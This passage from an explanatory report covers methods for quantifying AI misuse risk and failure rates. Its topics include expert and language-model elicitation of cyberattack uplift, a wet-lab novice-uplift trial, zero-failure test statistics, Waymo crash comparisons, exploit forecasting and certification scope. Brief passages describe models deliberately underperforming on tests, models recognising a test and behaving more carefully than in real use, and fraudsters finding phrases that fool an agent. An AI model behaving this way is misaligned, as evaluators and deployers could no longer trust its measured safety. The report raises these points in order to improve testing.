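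### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the six steps to nine kinds of cyberattack, measuring harm as expected economic damage per year. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the uplift. Nine accepted, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That scenario alone had about ten factors with five difficulty levels each, so each expert had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and revise them after the discussion. Language models produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

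The study compares the baseline with two levels of AI. The first is the best available in October 2025, when the leading models solved 55% of tasks in the Cybench benchmark and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. The second is a hypothetical model that reliably solves every task in both. The attackers' skill levels run from 1 (hobbyists) to 5 (top-priority operations by the most capable governments).

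| Attack | Attacker's skill | Estimated risk with October 2025 AI, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Higher (the largest increase) |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing and selling access to networks | 2 | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, small business | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, large business | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage, small infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
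| Sabotage, large infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

Risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was higher still with the hypothetical model. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. The number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage per attack each mattered a lot in some scenarios and little in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in risk.

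There are reasons to doubt that the two decreases are real. The rationale in the language models' output was that October 2025 tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. This is possible, but a skilled attacker could stop using a tool that didn't help. Murray and colleagues also found a technical cause. Some baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, with a small chance of very large values, and the language models often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. This lowered the average even when the best guess had hardly changed.

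Murray and colleagues give each estimated increase with a range covering the middle half of the simulated results. For the human experts' ransomware estimates, the average lies above this range, so at least three-quarters of the simulated results were below the average. A minority of very bad results pulled it up. The average alone therefore gives a poor idea of what the experts thought most likely.

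They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and some of their assumptions probably bias the results. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders don't improve their defences in response, which both push the estimates up. Their difficulty with extreme events pushes the estimates down. The October 2025 results are more than a year old, so they provide little evidence about what current models add.

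### Language models as stand-in experts

An expert panel can need up to a month of part-time work for each scenario, which is a strong reason to automate the panel's work. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented identities, such as an experienced leader of simulated attacks, and asked for estimates from each. They could compare the results with human judgement on the small-business ransomware scenario.

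The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. Because the formula multiplies its factors, such gaps can compound. An estimator that was 70% too low on attackers, attempts and damage would get 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3%, of the correct total. In the study, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

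The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. This could be a sign of accuracy, but it may only reflect that all five were versions of one model. A second round, in which a human panel is supposed to learn from its discussion, didn't improve the estimates. The language model sometimes estimated less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions stated that this AI could solve all the easier ones too.

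The human experts also made some strange judgements. One gave a value for a factor with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The experts also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

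Language models have since become better forecasters of world events. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, still had a modest lead. Their organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, has since announced that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this because the human forecasts in the comparison come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment, a forecasting business, has an interest in the answer, but its objection to the old baseline is reasonable.

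The arguments on both sides of that dispute leave open whether language models can estimate the uplift from AI. Researchers can score an election forecast a few weeks later, but they have no known correct answers for scoring estimates of how much a model with a given benchmark score helps a ransomware gang. Until they do, a large gap between the estimates of human and simulated experts shows that at least one group is wrong, but not which one.

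### Order-of-magnitude bands

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) use broad bands of likelihood instead of precise probabilities. As Murray and colleagues describe the method, an assessor estimates the likelihood of a scenario by multiplying three probabilities: that a model has the dangerous capability, that someone misuses the capability if the model has it, and that the misuse leads to harm. The assessor then places this likelihood in one of several bands, each defined by odds and spanning orders of magnitude. A ten-level matrix combines the band with the severity of the harm, which ranges from marginal to globally catastrophic.

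Bands suit analysts who can tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk but can't say whether the first is 0.1% or 0.2%. Unlike labels such as "low" and "very low", bands have numerical limits that other people can dispute. But the range widens quickly when an assessor combines bands. If each of the three probabilities has a band whose top is ten times its bottom, their product could vary by a factor of 1,000.

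A band can also be too wide to support a decision. If an assessor puts the refund agent's fraud losses between 10 and 100 a year, the retailer can't tell whether they exceed its target of 20. The retailer would have to split the band or move its target to the edge of a band. For a catastrophe whose probability is uncertain by a factor of 100, the extra detail in SaferAI's method may do little to improve the final estimate, although it still shows which step of the attack deserves more research.

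### Testing a judgement with an experiment

Experts disagree about how much AI would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Experiments can answer part of that question. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete five tasks. All could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

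The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the interval is wide enough that AI could cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than double it.

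Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few people finishing, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. The estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A modest benefit seems more likely than none. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect" on the core tasks.

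Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the outcome before they knew it:

| | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the subject best, made the least accurate forecasts, but the groups were small enough that the differences between them could be due to chance. If 27% of the people with AI had succeeded, there would have been about 21 successes instead of four. The forecasts were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but less clearly wrong about how much AI would help, since the ratio of 27% to 12% is 2.25, which is within the trial's interval.

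In a risk model, an analyst could now replace the experts' opinion about this factor with the pooled ratio of 1.42 and its range. The other factors would remain judgements. The trial didn't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how much harm a successful one would do. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials, as a real attacker would.

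After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A large outbreak is one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and human-caused outbreaks include laboratory accidents. The small revision seems sensible because the results are evidence about only one part of the problem.

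### What the trial leaves open about newer models

The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied a novice's chances of success on a typical task by much more than 2.6. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill at using them will both improve.

There is some evidence that newer models would help more. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they report that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Bad advice may have held the participants back, as well as a lack of practical skill. This makes a larger effect plausible, but better advice might still improve laboratory results less than expected.

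In 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outscored 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This interval doesn't overlap with the range of 0.74 to 2.62 from the physical laboratory study. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but an analyst who had used the computer-based result to predict laboratory performance would probably have overestimated it.

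That is a reason for caution about step 5 of SaferAI's method, which draws conclusions about real attacks from benchmark scores. The gap between the two may be smaller for cyberattacks, since both the attacks and the benchmark tasks are carried out on computers. For harms that involve physical work, a benchmark score is weak evidence of uplift until someone has tested how the two are related.

After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Those predictions may be too low if the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found were the main obstacle.

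### The objection of false precision

Many people distrust numbers of this kind, with some reason. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI and attributes it to the speed of technological change. In such a field, an estimate of "eight fraudulent refunds a year" can be mistaken for a count. A manager may copy the 8 into a presentation without its range, and people may then forget that it started as a guess.

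The range can also mislead, because it covers only what the experts know they are unsure about, and they may all be wrong for the same reason. Murray and colleagues give the example of tests that don't reveal everything a model can do, perhaps because it deliberately underperforms. Every estimate based on its scores would then be too low. The researchers expect that this possibility, if included in their risk models, would outweigh every other source of uncertainty.

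Murray and colleagues reply that numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree. Two analysts who call the refund agent's fraud risk "moderate" may never notice that one expects a 1% success rate and the other 8%. Once they write the figures down, they know what to test. In the outbreak survey, the middle half of the forecasters' first answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference that a shared word such as "low" could easily have hidden. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial results, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything about outbreaks.

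Their other reply, that events can prove a number wrong, is weaker for rare harms. If the chance of a large outbreak were 0.2% a year, there would be an 82% chance of a century without one. If the annual chance were ten times smaller, that figure would be 98%. A century without an outbreak would therefore hardly help anyone choose between the two annual estimates. Cyberattacks are frequent enough to count, but AI models and attack rates are both changing quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of a change AI caused. It is easier to refute an estimate of a single step, as the laboratory trial did with the forecast that 27% of novices with AI would succeed.

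The objection is a good reason not to let a point estimate decide whether a system is safe enough. It does not justify going back to adjectives, which come from the same uncertain judgements. A sensible compromise is to accept an elicited estimate as evidence that a system meets a limit only if the whole range is within that limit, and to ask the experts how confident they are in the range. The refund agent fails this test because the top of its range, 32, is above the limit of 20. If the retailer deploys the agent anyway and audits its refunds, it will have a much better idea within a year of whether the specialists were right.

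## Measuring failure rates in tests and in operation

An audit would let the retailer replace its specialists' judgement with a measured estimate. This works best for the refund agent's ordinary errors, which should occur at a steadier rate than fraud. The retailer's target is at most 20 of these errors a year, or 1 in 10,000 requests. An agent that meets this target seldom fails, so the retailer will often have to draw its conclusion from an audit that finds no errors.

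### What a clean test run proves

Suppose the vendor tests the agent on 3,000 past requests, chosen at random, and finds no wrongful payments. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the agent errs on a fraction p of requests, and each error is independent of the others, its chance of getting through n requests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

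(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.1%, or up to about 200 wrongful payments a year at 200,000 requests. The vendor can therefore truthfully report a perfect test score for an agent that makes ten times as many errors as the retailer will tolerate.

To show a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the vendor needs about 30,000 clean tests. Each failure raises the number:

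| Wrongful payments found | Tests needed to show at most 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit per year if the vendor ran only 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 200 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 320 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 420 |
| 3 | 78,000 | 520 |

The 95% confidence level describes how rarely the method misleads people. About one in 20 agents whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass 30,000 tests by luck. An agent that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the target, because that chance also depends on what the retailer knew about the agent beforehand.

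The vendor should decide on the number of tests before it starts. Suppose it plans 30,000, sees one error, and then continues to 47,000. An agent that fails exactly 1 in 10,000 tests now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%, so the vendor can claim only about 92% confidence. Fixing the agent and deleting the error from the count would be worse, because the repaired agent is a new version with no test record.

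A strict test also rejects good agents. To have a 90% chance of passing 30,000 tests without an error, an agent must err at most about once in 285,000 requests. If the vendor runs 47,000 tests and allows one error, an agent that errs once in 89,000 requests has the same chance of passing. The longer test costs more, but a vendor with a decent agent may prefer it.

The retailer could do all this, though it would be tedious. The agent receives 30,000 requests in about 55 days, and auditing them all at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours. The retailer could save time by checking only the requests that the agent paid, since a refusal can't be a wrongful payment. If the agent pays half of all requests, 20 wrongful payments a year is 1 in 5,000 payments, and a random sample of 15,000 payments with none wrongful would be enough.

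### When failures are very rare

For more serious failures, the amount of testing required by the same arithmetic soon becomes impossible. Butler and Finelli made this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). To support a claim that its software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a manufacturer would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one computer.

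They also considered getting around the problem by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Two versions that each failed once in 10,000 hours would rarely fail together if their failures were independent, but experiments had found that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing that the versions fail independently enough would take about as much testing as measuring the combined system directly.

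According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), someone who starts with no particular view of a system's failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should estimate a t/(t + s) chance of another s hours without one. The record alone therefore supports at most a 50% chance of another failure-free period of the same length. After 30,000 requests without a failure, the refund agent has a 50% chance of handling another 30,000 without one, and only a 13% chance of going a year without one.

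*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

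Measuring the death rate takes far longer than setting an upper bound on it. The precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of failures counted, and an estimate within 20% of the truth needs (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 failures. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need even more miles. Injuries are much easier to study because people report about 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be informative.

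Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate that driverless cars were safe before they went on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) noted that accurate measurement might therefore have to wait until many of the cars were already on the road.

### Driverless cars after 271 million miles

By 2015 Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, too few to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. Google's project became the driverless taxi company Waymo, which by the end of June 2026 had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

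Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
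| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation, the standard method for counts of rare events, using the numbers in the table. They leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark, so they are slightly too narrow. The top row has the widest interval because three crashes are compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, though even 8.8 is far below 58.

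These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the surface streets of these cities. The result doesn't depend much on Waymo's assumptions about unreported crashes. Waymo raises the human benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower.

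Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its paper *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. The reinsurer Swiss Re led that comparison with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

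The benefit varies by type of crash. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo's latest figures show a reduction of only 48% for injury crashes in which one vehicle hits another from behind. This may be partly because Waymo's cars can't prevent careless driving by the people behind them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were themselves hit from behind only 40% less often.

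The data don't yet establish that Waymo's cars cause or suffer fewer deaths. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths and uses a national average that includes freeways, motorcycles and heavy trucks. A fleet with that average death rate would have about three deaths on average over Waymo's mileage, and with such small numbers chance could easily hide a moderate difference. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low.

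Even the count of serious crashes could change, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Only three are confirmed so far, and two more would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles, and the cities it covers get little snow. The comparison also pools every software version since the service began. The human benchmark is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that a new version has a lower rate. This would take weeks, since Waymo drives millions of miles a week, and in that time a version worse than its predecessors could go unnoticed in the pooled figures.

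The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that a Waymo is safer than a sober driver who is paying attention. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, which makes their crash rate hard to calculate. The insurance study also made a tougher comparison, with people driving recent car models, and Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims.

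Results for a single city need more careful interpretation. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The figures cover different outcomes and periods, and the choice of benchmark probably matters too. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and crowded districts have more crashes. IIHS used averages for the wider urban area. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

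Crash rates can be calculated only for Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage data. Companies must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, but not mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types from 2021 to 2024, which doesn't require mileage. A company with a reassuring mix, such as a small share of crashes at intersections, could still have cars that crash twice as often as everyone else's.

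Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It uses these crash data comparisons only after release, to check whether that process worked.

### How a count can mislead

The 3/n formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, that errors are independent, that the system stays the same, and that someone notices every failure. All four assumptions could be false for the refund agent.

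Suppose all 3,000 test requests came with clear receipts, while 5% of real customers send blurred photographs. If the agent wrongly pays 1% of the blurred ones, that makes 100 wrongful payments a year, and testing more clear receipts would not reveal them. The retailer can look for such mismatches by comparing the test set with its logs on the share of photographs, the languages, the kinds of product and the size of the claims. A difference between the error rates in testing and in an early audit is another sign. Sampling test cases at random from recent requests avoids much of the problem, but customers' habits change, and returns in January may be very different from returns in June.

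Correlated errors reduce the effective size of a test set. A vendor short of real examples might write 100 requests and have a language model produce 30 variations of each. If all the variations of a request succeed or fail together, the 3,000 tests count as only 100 independent ones. The upper limit is then 3%, or 6,000 wrongful payments a year. Even a mild correlation of 0.1 within each group cuts the effective number of tests to about 770, which makes the limit roughly 780 payments. Correlation usually appears as clusters of failures. The vendor can count groups instead of individual tests, which lowers the test count but avoids overstating the evidence.

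Failure rates measured in testing don't predict failure rates in use when people deliberately try to defraud the agent. An odd phrase that fools the agent might turn up in one ordinary request in a million, so a random sample would almost certainly miss it. A fraudster can try hundreds of phrases, find one that works and post it on a forum, which can make an error that was very rare in testing the most common one in use. Attackers may therefore succeed more often than even paid testers did. A sudden run of similar requests, or a success rate that climbs from month to month, would be a sign to the retailer that people have adapted.

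After each update to the agent, the old count may no longer apply. Strictly, 30,000 clean requests handled by version 3.1 are evidence only about version 3.1. The vendor needs 55 days of traffic to collect them, so if it ships a new version every month, no version gets a long enough record. The company that supplies the underlying language model may also change it without the retailer noticing. Rerunning a fixed set of tests after every update will catch large changes for the worse, but it won't show that the new version errs less than once in 10,000 requests, and the vendor may gradually tune the agent to those tests.

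The retailer also has to recognise wrongful payments. If the checker, whether a person or another language model, catches only half of them, the true upper limit is twice the calculated one, and the retailer needs 60,000 clean tests instead of 30,000. To test the checker, the retailer can include payments that it already knows to be wrongful. If the checker catches all 50 of these, it probably catches at least 94% of similar cases. A checker can also flag legitimate payments by mistake. If it did so for one in 1,000, it would produce 30 false alarms in 30,000 tests, and someone would have to review them.

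To decide which crashes to count, Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records of crashes involving highly automated vehicles. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these, including incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or in which the car only ran over small debris. They read the written accounts of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police, or possibly would have, in 22% of them. Two of the three authors had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any case without agreement. With a looser standard, they would have counted several times as many crashes. They consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow. The federal rules have since moved closer to the thresholds that apply to human drivers.

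Testing AI models is harder than crash research in one respect, because a capable model may recognise that it is in a test and behave more carefully than it would with a real customer. Test requests are often recognisable by their invented names, round prices or receipts that all share one layout. An evaluator can look for references to testing in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A better check is to compare its behaviour on obviously artificial requests with its behaviour on real ones replayed from the logs. If it does noticeably worse on the replayed requests, the artificial tests have understated its failure rate. Auditing live payments avoids the problem, but it finds errors only after the money has gone.

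### Getting more out of fewer tests

An assessor usually knows something about a system before the first test. Conservative Bayesian inference lets her use that knowledge without overstating it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a prior distribution over every possible error rate. In the conservative version, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that she can defend, and the calculation assumes the least favourable prior distribution that fits them.

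Suppose she is 90% sure, before testing, that the refund agent errs at most once in 100,000 requests. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% of her belief sits just above the target of 1 in 10,000, where errors are hardest to detect. After n clean tests, her confidence that the agent meets the target is at least:

0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean tests, instead of 30,000. If she had been only 50% sure at the start, she would have needed about 32,700, slightly more than the simple formula requires. Most of the saving comes from her initial 90% confidence, which she has to justify with evidence other than the tests, such as the record of a very similar agent. Otherwise the result is largely an elicited estimate, supported only in part by testing.

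In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test request is to get a harmful answer, even when none has appeared. A language model's words are generated partly at random, so a request that gets a safe answer on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the thousandth. Most of the estimated probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. By fitting a curve to the largest probabilities in a small sample of requests, the researchers could forecast the largest in a much larger sample. The forecasts worked for several behaviours, including answering requests about dangerous chemicals, at up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

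For the refund agent, this method could give an early warning even when tests find no errors. Two agents might both make no errors in 3,000 tests, while one comes close to paying wrongly on a dozen requests. The method assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who invent new tricks. It also needs the model's word probabilities or many repeated answers to each request, and a vendor that rents its model from another company may have to pay for the repeats.

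Evaluators can also test difficult cases more often than they occur in operation and correct for this afterwards. If blurred receipts make up 5% of requests but cause most of the errors, the vendor could use them for half of its tests and then give them only 5% of the weight. Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), tested a more elaborate version on small language models and found that it estimated the probabilities of rare outputs better than ordinary random sampling. For this to work, someone has to know, or be able to search for, what makes a case difficult.

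Simulation can test a driving system over more miles than any fleet could drive, without wrecking real cars. *TeraSim* (2025) simulated ordinary traffic and ran the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, through about 6,000 episodes. The simulated car crashed 0.00416 times per mile, about 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for an average human driver.

But the simulator gave the software the exact position of every other vehicle, so the result excludes mistakes in recognising objects. The software also failed often. For a system as good as a human driver, the clean run would have to be about 1.6 million simulated miles. A computer can simulate that many, but small errors in how the simulated drivers behave could then matter more than the number of miles.

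Waymo has used simulation to study whether its software would reduce deaths, which can't be determined from its mileage. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make fewer deaths plausible, but they cover only crashes that human drivers had already had, and a driverless car might have fatal crashes that no human driver would cause.

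### From severity scores to exploit forecasts

Computer security has moved from severity scores to probabilities on a large scale. For years, companies used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide which software vulnerabilities to fix first. It rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, needs a password, or could read or alter data. A score of 7.0 or more is "high", and 9.0 or more is "critical".

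The usual base score doesn't reflect how often anyone attacks the flaw. For example, criminals may exploit a medium flaw every day and never attack a critical one in a program that nobody uses. Despite its decimal places, the score works much like a risk tier.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security incident teams, publishes EPSS and updates its forecasts daily. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues described the third version in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). Security companies with sensors across the internet supplied 6.4 million observations of exploitation from July 2016 to December 2022. Attackers had targeted 12,243 vulnerabilities, about 6% of all those published. The researchers trained a statistical model to find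 which of 1,477 features predicted an attack, including the vulnerability's age, the software's maker and whether anyone had published working attack code.

FIRST checked the forecasts of 1 October 2023 against what attackers did over the next 30 days. In that time, attackers exploited about 2.8% of the vulnerabilities in the comparison.

| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all vulnerabilities to fix | Share of exploited vulnerabilities included | Share of fixes that were for exploited vulnerabilities |
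|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7.0 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

A company that picked vulnerabilities at random would have been right 2.8% of the time, so the CVSS rule, at 4%, did only a little better. The EPSS rule was right about two-thirds of the time and took about a twentieth of the work, but it missed 37% of the exploited vulnerabilities, while the CVSS rule missed 18%. A company that can't accept this can lower the EPSS cut-off and fix more vulnerabilities. It can choose a cut-off sensibly because it knows roughly how much work each one would take and how many exploited vulnerabilities it would miss.

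EPSS forecasts only whether an attack will happen, so a company still has to consider how much damage one would do to its own systems. The forecasts also rely on sensors that miss some attacks. If a government quietly uses a flaw against three embassies, the flaw may be recorded as never exploited. Because attackers change their methods, the model needs regular retraining on new data. FIRST released a fourth version in March 2025.

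This was possible because every published vulnerability has a shared identification number, several companies agreed to pool their observations, attacks are common, and each forecast can be checked within a month. Retailers with refund agents have no shared definition of a wrongful payment and no pooled records. A single retailer could still start by auditing a random sample of requests each month and logging, for every request, the agent's version, the evidence it received and the amount it paid.

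## Obtaining a safety certificate and reading its scope

An outside assessor could check records like these. Suppose the vendor of the refund agent already has a tier and an audit of past refunds, and wants a certificate to show other retailers. The vendor has to define what is being certified, choose requirements, gather evidence, have someone assess it, and obtain a statement with a clear scope. Someone then has to monitor the agent and renew or withdraw the certificate. The tier and the estimate help, but each step also needs something that neither provides.

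| Step | What a tier contributes | What an estimate contributes | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the object | A list of the agent's tools and permissions | The conditions of use behind the number | Exact versions of every part |
| Choose requirements | How strict to be | A failure rate to use as a limit | Written criteria for passing and failing |
| Gather evidence | What to test first | Counted failures or expert ranges | Evidence on requirements that have no rate, such as logging |
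| Assess | How deep the assessment should go | A result that the assessor can recalculate | A competent, independent assessor |
| Issue the statement | Very little | A rate and its uncertainty | Scope, exclusions and an end date |
| Monitor | Changes in permissions to look out for | The number of failures to expect | Someone with access to live data |
| Withdraw or renew | A prompt to reassess if the tier rises | A count that triggers suspension | An issuer with the power to act |

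### Defining the object

A certificate needs a more precise description of the system than "the refund agent". The agent's behaviour depends on its language model, the vendor's instructions, its tools and filters, and the retailer's refund policy. A change to any of these could change how often the agent wrongly pays refunds, so the assessor needs a version number or date for each.

AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, leaves much of this to the vendor. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Sensiba, a firm that audits against AIUC-1, begins by defining the product or agent and reviewing its architecture. But the scheme does not define an AI agent, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor therefore decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and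 data. The vendor could get the refund agent certified with a $50 payment limit and then sell it to a retailer that sets the limit at $500.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, instead covers an organisation's management system for AI, which includes its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. A vendor could be certified to this standard while its agent makes 400 wrongful payments a year. The certificate gives the retailer some reason to expect that the vendor records such errors and tries to correct them, but it contains no failure rate.

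Certifiers also have to meet requirements. iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) lists a companion standard for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. BSI, for example, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from three national accreditation bodies. Shared requirements make it more likely that two certifiers would judge the same vendor alike, though they would still be judging the vendor's management.

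### Choosing the requirements

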